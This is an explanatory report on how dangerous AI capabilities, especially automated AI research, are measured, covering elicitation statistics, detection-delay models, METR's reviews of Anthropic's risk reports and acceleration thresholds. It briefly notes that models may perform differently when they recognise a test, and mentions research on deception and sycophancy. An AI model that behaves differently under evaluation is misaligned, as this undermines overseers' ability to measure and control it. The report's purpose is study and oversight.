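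A run of failures gives less reassurance than it seems to. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If all ten attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, that limit falls to about 1%. (A two-sided 95% interval puts the limit for ten failures at 31%, because it leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) On a computer, 300 attempts at $10 each cost $3,000. In a laboratory with room for 20 people at a time, 300 eight-week attempts would take more than two years.

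Even a 1% success rate gives a user with 50 attempts about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that such a user has no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 2,900 failures in a row, or nearly 60 for each of the user's attempts. That would cost about $29,000 for a hacking task at AISI's average price, and no laboratory could run that many trials of a biological task.

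### Why the gap is smaller in some fields

AI companies do much of the elicitation for coding and AI research as part of their normal business. They sell coding tools, so they have a reason to improve the scaffolds, prompts and training behind them. Open Philanthropy noted that the companies also have a strong incentive to make models better at AI research, because this speeds up their own development. Their engineers use the models every day and notice when a new method works better. In these fields, the gap between a company's best result and what anyone else could get is therefore probably small, although outside testers without the company's internal tools may see a larger one.

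Dangerous biology has no such market. Companies train their public models to refuse the relevant requests, so ordinary use reveals little about what the models could do without refusals. Testers need specialists and a helpful-only version, and some of the most informative tests need a laboratory. Robotics has customers, but someone has to connect the model to a particular robot and adapt it to the robot's sensors and movements. A poor result may be due to the robot or the connecting software as much as the model. Hacking resembles coding in most respects, because defenders pay for tools that find weaknesses and a computer can check the results. Even there, AISI's results show that testers can miss most of what a model can do if they set a small budget.

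Companies also vary widely in what they disclose. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation that eight companies had reported for their leading models. Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In hacking tests, Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts and OpenAI allowed 12. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute recorded "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done more than they published, but outsiders could not judge how far their models' scores fell short of what a determined user could get.

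### How late testers might notice a danger

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how imperfect testing leads to late warnings. They place all danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that evaluators can rank tests by the level of danger each one detects. Evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate. Because an AI system in the model always fails tests above its true level, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

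The quality of testing at each level is its sensitivity, r. If sensitivity is the same everywhere, and a system has passed the threshold by a distance d, then

**chance that evaluators have not noticed = e^(−r × d)**

A system that has passed the threshold by one unit has a 61% chance of going unnoticed if the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5, and a 14% chance if they have a sensitivity of 2. When sensitivity is constant, the estimate settles at about 1/r below the system's true level, which is two units too low at a sensitivity of 0.5 and half a unit too low at 2. When sensitivity varies, r × d becomes the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's true level.

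The table shows results for several testing programmes. Danger rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5 except in the last row. A missed crossing is one that evaluators still haven't noticed when danger reaches 10. The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 are the values that fit the published results.

| Testing programme | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
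| Sensitivity 2 throughout | almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Sensitivity 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 40% | 1.3 steps |
| Threshold set above the point where sensitivity drops | over 80% | about 1 step |

The average delay can be misleading by itself. When the weaker programme loses its harder tests, its average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.3 because evaluators now never notice many of the crossings they would have noticed late. The last row resembles what happens when tests saturate below a threshold.

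Bova and colleagues recommend splitting funding between tests near the current level of AI systems and harder tests near the threshold. Evaluators who fund only the first kind fall further behind as systems improve, while those who fund only the second don't see the danger approaching and may cut their budgets because nothing seems to be happening. In one simulation, competition between companies reduces spending on new tests over time. The early tests work well, which could give people confidence in the programme, but sensitivity collapses just past the threshold.

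The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either organisation's work. Danger rarely fits on one scale, since a model may be good at planning an experiment but bad at correcting one that has failed. False alarms also happen, for example when a model has found the answers online. The formula also treats sensitivity at each level as a separate chance to notice the danger, but one poor scaffold can lower a model's scores on every test. Still, under the formula, money spent on elicitation serves the same purpose as money spent on harder tests, because both raise sensitivity.

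### Acting before the threshold

Tests tend to understate what a determined user could get a model to do, so a developer can require safeguards at a score below the threshold. This safety margin has to cover that understatement (the elicitation gap), statistical error and any progress before the next test.

AISI gives an example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer that sets its threshold at 30% but tests with the smaller budget would need to act at 5%. This assumes an attacker will use no more than 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. In this example that would be about 5.4 points, so 200 million tokens would raise the success rate to roughly 41%. If the price of a token halves, an attacker can buy twice as many with the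 same money, so the same model becomes more dangerous.

A margin based on old models may be too small for new ones. In AISI's hacking tests, the larger budget increased the length of the tasks one recent model could complete from 40 minutes to 4 hours, or about sixfold, and the increase for the best models was about sevenfold. Developers also keep training models after testing them. A later version of Mythos Preview got better results than the earlier one, and AISI concluded that its estimates can change significantly without a new release. Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test, which adds an error of unknown size.

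A wide margin also means that the developer will sometimes restrict a model that poses little danger. Better elicitation makes this less likely by allowing a narrower margin. For hacking, a few thousand dollars of extra computing might let the developer measure what a model can do with a larger budget instead of guessing. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold, so a developer has no agreed number from which to subtract a margin. It can still add safeguards once its tests no longer rule out the capability.

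## How well can AI companies measure AI's ability to do their own research?

The ability to do AI research ought to be the easiest dangerous capability to measure. Help with biological weapons looks harder, because developers have no agreed number to measure it against. In AI research, small experiments can run day and night, the results are already on a computer, and the people who judge them are AI researchers themselves. These researchers also use the models all day, so a company can continuously observe how its models perform in real work without recruiting anyone for a trial.

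*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and notes that existing tests mostly cover software engineering. It is also easy to confuse what a model can do on a set task with how much of a company's work it does, or with how much faster the company works as a result. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether its models could replace its researchers, or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Test scores and counts of AI-written code are relevant to both parts of the threshold but don't measure either directly.

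### Tests made from research tasks

METR released an early test of this kind, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. A computer scores each solution. For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. AI agents at that time made early improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

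METR's better-known set of software tasks measures models by the length of task they can complete, much as AISI does for hacking. Understanding AI describes how METR timed hired programmers instead of guessing how long each task would take. One task, which takes programmers about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Timing people puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that took a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took about three hours.

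Many of these tests have since become too easy for models. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what it could measure without writing new tasks.

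Anthropic's own tests also saturated. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task the company had. In one task, the model rewrites a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, to make it faster. An online summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives the best speed-up as 399 times for Mythos Preview, 252 times for Opus 4.5 and 190 times for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 despite being newer, so a model's best result on one task was an unreliable measure of its general ability even before the tests saturated.

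Despite these scores, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic again described its task tests as saturating in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company also wrote there that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, a speedup that no task test could have measured.

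Chan and colleagues write that real AI research has vague goals, lasts longer than a test and needs coordination between projects. They also write that most tests have the model work alone, whereas companies mostly use models alongside people. They therefore conclude that rising test scores can show that automation of AI research is getting closer, but might not show how far away it is.

Harder tests would help, but people have to attempt them too for the scores to be meaningful. The 71 attempts at RE-Bench took experts 568 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in a later trial, that would cost about $85,000. The same number of attempts at month-long tasks, at about 160 working hours each, would cost $1.7 million.

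### How much of the work Claude does

Instead of testing its models, a company can count the work they do. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported a lower share. The news site tokenfeed reported an eightfold increase in lines of code, which Anthropic thought almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

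These figures say little about speed, because researchers do other things besides write code. If coding takes up a share f of their time, and AI makes it s times faster, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]**

If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher's work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.67. If coding were ten times faster but checking the AI's code took a tenth of the researcher's original working time, the factor would fall to 1.35. In each case, the company could truthfully report that AI wrote nearly all of its code.

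Code also becomes less valuable on average when it is easy to produce. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of code with very little value.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share measures research more directly than the share of code Claude writes. It can also be far lower, because a model that writes all the code for an experiment but takes instructions at every step is not leading it.

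The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well Claude judges work done by Claude. It also depends on where the company draws the line between leading and assisting. The rise since February is so large that moderate rating errors could hardly explain all of it, unless the ratings became more generous over the period.

A 26% share is consistent with almost any speed-up. Suppose a company's staff lead 100 projects a year, and it then lets Claude lead 35 more, which is 26% of the new total of 135. If the extra projects are as useful as the others, the company gets 35% more done. If they are projects nobody would have bothered with before, it gets hardly any more done. The share also leaves out any help Claude gives with the 100 projects that people still lead, which could matter more than the 35 extra ones. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one contributor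 called such measures relatively useless because they ignore how AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

Even with a reliable figure for productivity, companies would still have to convert it into a figure for progress. People who work faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so progress speeds up by less than their work does. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure, but also argues that progress would double if everyone worked about five times faster. These estimates of the gain needed differ by a factor of eight, so the same staff survey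 could mean that a doubling is far off or close.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure a speed-up directly. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they already knew well. For each of the 246 real tasks they submitted, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR 2026, which also reports on a second trial).

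The measured slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved enormously since early 2025. The finding about self-reports matters more now. The experts were judging tasks they had just finished, and on average they were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. But METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the trial probably missed much of the benefit.

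The control condition caused the trouble because some programmers did not want to do half their work without AI and refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold tasks that AI helps with. Suppose ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the time overall. If programmers withhold two of the four tasks that AI helps with, the trial measures a saving of only 12.5% on the remaining eight. As the tools improve and save more time, programmers have more reason to withhold such tasks, so the trial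 misses more of the saving.

The measurements were also getting harder to interpret. Programmers who gave a task to an AI agent often did something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken them. Some chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, or produced work of a different quality.

METR has considered several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone a fixed task to do with or without AI. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the problem of people withholding tasks. But even fewer people would agree to give up AI completely, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. An AI company could run such a trial on its own researchers, the people of most interest, but it would have to slow down part of its research while its competitors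 carried on.

### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to stop using AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53, to learn how AI was changing their work. Its February 2026 Risk Report drew on a survey of only 16 people. METR's May review of the report concluded that the evidence was inadequate.

The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless described the model in its summary as "far from" being able to fully automate research. The report's detailed section, which METR quotes,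 used weaker wording, saying the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

Five of the 16 people surveyed did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it noted that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never answered the question directly.

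The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and its central question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The sample was also small. Even if 15 randomly chosen people all gave the reassuring answer, as many as 18% of all staff could disagree, by the formula for a run of failures.

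METR's other objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction. A survey about replacing a whole researcher might not detect this speed-up.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

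Anthropic's response addressed only part of the criticism. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer, and prepared a second version of its review that accounted for the correction. METR kept its objections to the wording, the answer options and the argument in both versions. Anthropic had already written that it hoped to develop new methods. For a later model, Mythos 5, it documented where the model fell short of human researchers across 886 uses, and examined the trend in the model's scores on a capabilities index.

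METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "less than 1%". These changes would take little effort and would probably make the next survey much better. They would not remove the problem METR found in its 2025 trial, where programmers misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just finished. Researchers may do no better at predicting what a new model could do after three months of engineering.

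### Solving problems and choosing them

Tests of separate research skills show that models' abilities are uneven. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each behaviour came with a way to measure it, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again.

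There is no such score for choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reran the test on three models in November. Two scored near chance, and the third scored below it.

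These scores are imprecise because the test has only 92 pairs. A model that scores 60% gets about 55 pairs right, compared with an average of 46 for guessing, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. A test would need about 200 pairs, all labeled by experts, to have a good chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from one that guesses. People match the labels only about three quarters of the time, so some of any model's errors may be due to the labels.

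Models have done better on other tests of research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. The predictions were checked against experimental results, not against expert opinion as in *TASTE*. Anthropic has also tested a narrower decision than which project to pursue. The company took hard points from real research sessions and checked whether Claude's suggestion for what to do next was better than the human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

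Models may really be worse at judging research whose value nobody can check quickly, which would fit how developers train them. Or expert opinion may be a poor measure of that value, and *TASTE* may therefore understate what the models can do. Evaluators could find out by funding a sample of the proposals and seeing which ones worked. That could take months or years, so evaluators would largely lose the advantage of fast experiments for this part of AI research.

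A model with poor judgement could still be dangerous because, as METR points out, people could set the direction while AI did everything else. But poor judgement limits what a company can infer from the model's best results. Success on ten well-measured problems is good evidence that AI can speed up work on similar problems, but weak evidence that it could run a research programme.

### Who can see the evidence

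The companies that do AI research hold the most informative data about it, and outsiders cannot test every model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that it did not plan to release and that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

Outside evaluators' access has improved over the year. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, Anthropic gave a small METR team some private documents and kept the right to veto the review, but it did not use the veto and redacted nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

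The first big product of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR called its access "unprecedented", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The data included Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

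METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

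METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together, even after seeing it. Publishing all of it would let more people try to interpret it, but they might still disagree.

Access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted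 the company's view that it might already be wrong. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If every company regularly reported the same figures, there would be less need for special investigations. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and discuss how hard each would be to collect and how reluctant companies might be to share it. The table gives their ratings for eight of the measures, with one weakness of each.

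| Measure | Ease of collecting | Sensitivity | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | High | Low | The tests saturate |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| Computing needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | AI is only one possible cause of a change |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for many reasons |
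| Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours do not show the quality of the work |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results are hard to compare over time |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies may define defects differently |
| AI's part in major decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff have to judge how much AI mattered |

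Task scores and staff surveys are the easiest measures to collect and share, but they were also the two least useful to Anthropic in February. Measures of how a company actually uses AI are harder to collect or more revealing to competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Companies could report AI's part in major decisions and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rise in that share may mean that companies are replacing people with AI, or just that they are buying more chips for larger training runs.

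Anthropic's September measurements cover some of the same topics. The company published figures on the share of research that Claude leads, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing. It plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, which would at least let someone else check how Claude rates its own work. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

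Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together, because most of them can mislead on their own. For example, the number of researchers at a company could rise, rather than fall, as AI automates more of their work. While some tasks still need a person, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so the company may keep hiring more of them until AI can do the last of those tasks.

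## Can a speed-up in AI progress be detected in time?

AI companies can also look for signs of automated research in how fast their models improve. If AI systems do a large part of the research and do it well, models should improve faster than before. With this approach, a company doesn't have to ask staff how productive they feel or work out how much of the research AI leads, but it does need a measure of progress, a normal pace to compare it with, and a way to tell what caused any change.

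### How three companies define a speed-up

Anthropic will consider its AI research threshold met if automation causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares that rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

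The April 2026 wording (version 3.2), which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, was easier to satisfy. It left out the comparison with the fastest past rate and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a threshold for a model that causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace has to last "sustainably for several months". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives no number. Its threshold applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

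### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two normal years of progress in one year. In its example, the computing used for training triples in a normal year, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of computing. The effective scale-up in a normal year is therefore 9-fold (3 × 3), so doubled progress means an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in a single year.

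If computing still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of improvement in methods. Researchers would have to speed up by even more than a factor of three, because they depend on computing for experiments as well as on their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

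**pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)**

If computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of AI progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much when the speed-up begins, and perhaps ten times as much after several months, because researchers will have used up the easier ideas. This estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but far below the 40-fold gain that Anthropic thought necessary when it assessed Mythos Preview.

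In the same model, researchers who become twice as productive improve their methods only about 1.4 times as fast. Methods account for half of normal progress in Anthropic's example, so overall progress would speed up by about 21%.

### From a definition to a calculation

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a definition that could fit all three companies' wording. A model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

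The calculation starts with a capabilities index. Anterola and colleagues chose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), partly because it keeps working as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard enough. It uses item response theory, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability statistically from the same results, so models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

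Analysts then fit a straight line to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. The slope of that line is the baseline, r₀. If analysts kept adding recent models to the fit, a steady acceleration would also raise the baseline, and they might never see a break in the trend.

Finally, they calculate the slope between two of the company's successive best models, where C is a model's score and t its release date:

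**r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)**

The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. If releases come faster than that, analysts compare the newest model with an earlier one.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI, and Anterola and colleagues interpret "several months" as three. They chose three because it makes the extra progress equal to what Anthropic's doubling would produce in a year:

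**extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × r₀ × years**

Doubling the pace of progress for a year adds (2 − 1) × r₀ × 1 = r₀ of extra progress. Five times the pace for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × r₀ × ¼, which is also r₀. Either way, models end up one normal year ahead. If capability grows exponentially rather than linearly, they end up ahead by a factor of e^r₀ in both cases. The result assumes that the companies' different baseline periods have the same slope. It also depends on the choice of three months, since five times the pace for six months would give twice as much extra progress.

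The two thresholds require equal extra progress, but they are not interchangeable. If progress ran at three times the normal pace for a year, models would end up two normal years ahead, twice as far as the proposed threshold requires. Yet the company would not cross that threshold, because the ratio would never reach five. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that every company could accept, but a company that wants an early warning would need a lower ratio.

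### The Mythos Preview example

Anterola and colleagues tried their method on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Models compared | Scores | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

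Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the test uses Opus 4.5. The index rose by 16 points in both the baseline period and the later one. Anthropic took 357 days to gain the first 16 points and 134 days to gain the second, so the later rise was 2.66 times as fast. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF and warn that they are slightly imprecise. If every score were off by one point, the ratio could be between about 2.1 and 3.4.

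Mythos Preview therefore falls well short of five times the baseline, but the same figures show more than a doubling. Whether they meet Anthropic's definition depends on how long the pace lasts and what caused it. At the baseline pace, the index would have risen by 6 points in 134 days, so Anthropic was 10 points ahead of the baseline. A doubling sustained for a year would put it 16.4 points ahead. At the pace of those 134 days, Anthropic would have reached that lead around the beginning of July 2026. Under its policy, a doubling that the company expects also counts, so it does not have to wait until then.

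When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. By that account, the pace of AI progress had more than doubled, but the threshold did not apply.

### What sped up Anthropic's progress?

By November 2026, outsiders had more data from METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, which used the same internal index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives 1.9 as the central estimate and adds that METR was uncertain about the cause. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

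Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In the first week of November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it determined that it had. Because the central estimate was just below two and the range was so wide, deciding whether the threshold had been met also required a judgement about where progress was heading.

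METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers can only check whether other explanations fit the public data.

Better training methods are one such explanation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, found that three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, when companies began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still running in late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI accounted for almost all of this 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year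 later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

A large new model could also explain part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. The chart's recent trend is 29 points a year, well below the 43.6 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A slope drawn between two models can be badly distorted if one is unusually good.

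More data will help, though perhaps less than hoped. If automation leads to further automation, progress should keep accelerating, while a one-off improvement in training should raise it to a new, steady pace. But Cotra argues that even a steady fast pace requires increasing help from AI, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. A steady pace would therefore not rule out automation.

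### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason and follow instructions. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

**loss = −(average logarithm of the probability given to each correct token)**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity indicate better predictions.

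*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code, and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help that publishing the results would give competitors.

Two days later, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, those rates mean that perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, would suggest a slowdown. Cotra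 and Denain left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit and discuss what further data would help to interpret the change.

The ratio is high partly because the earlier slope was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. At the new rate, the loss would fall as much in about six months as it did from 2022 to February 2026.

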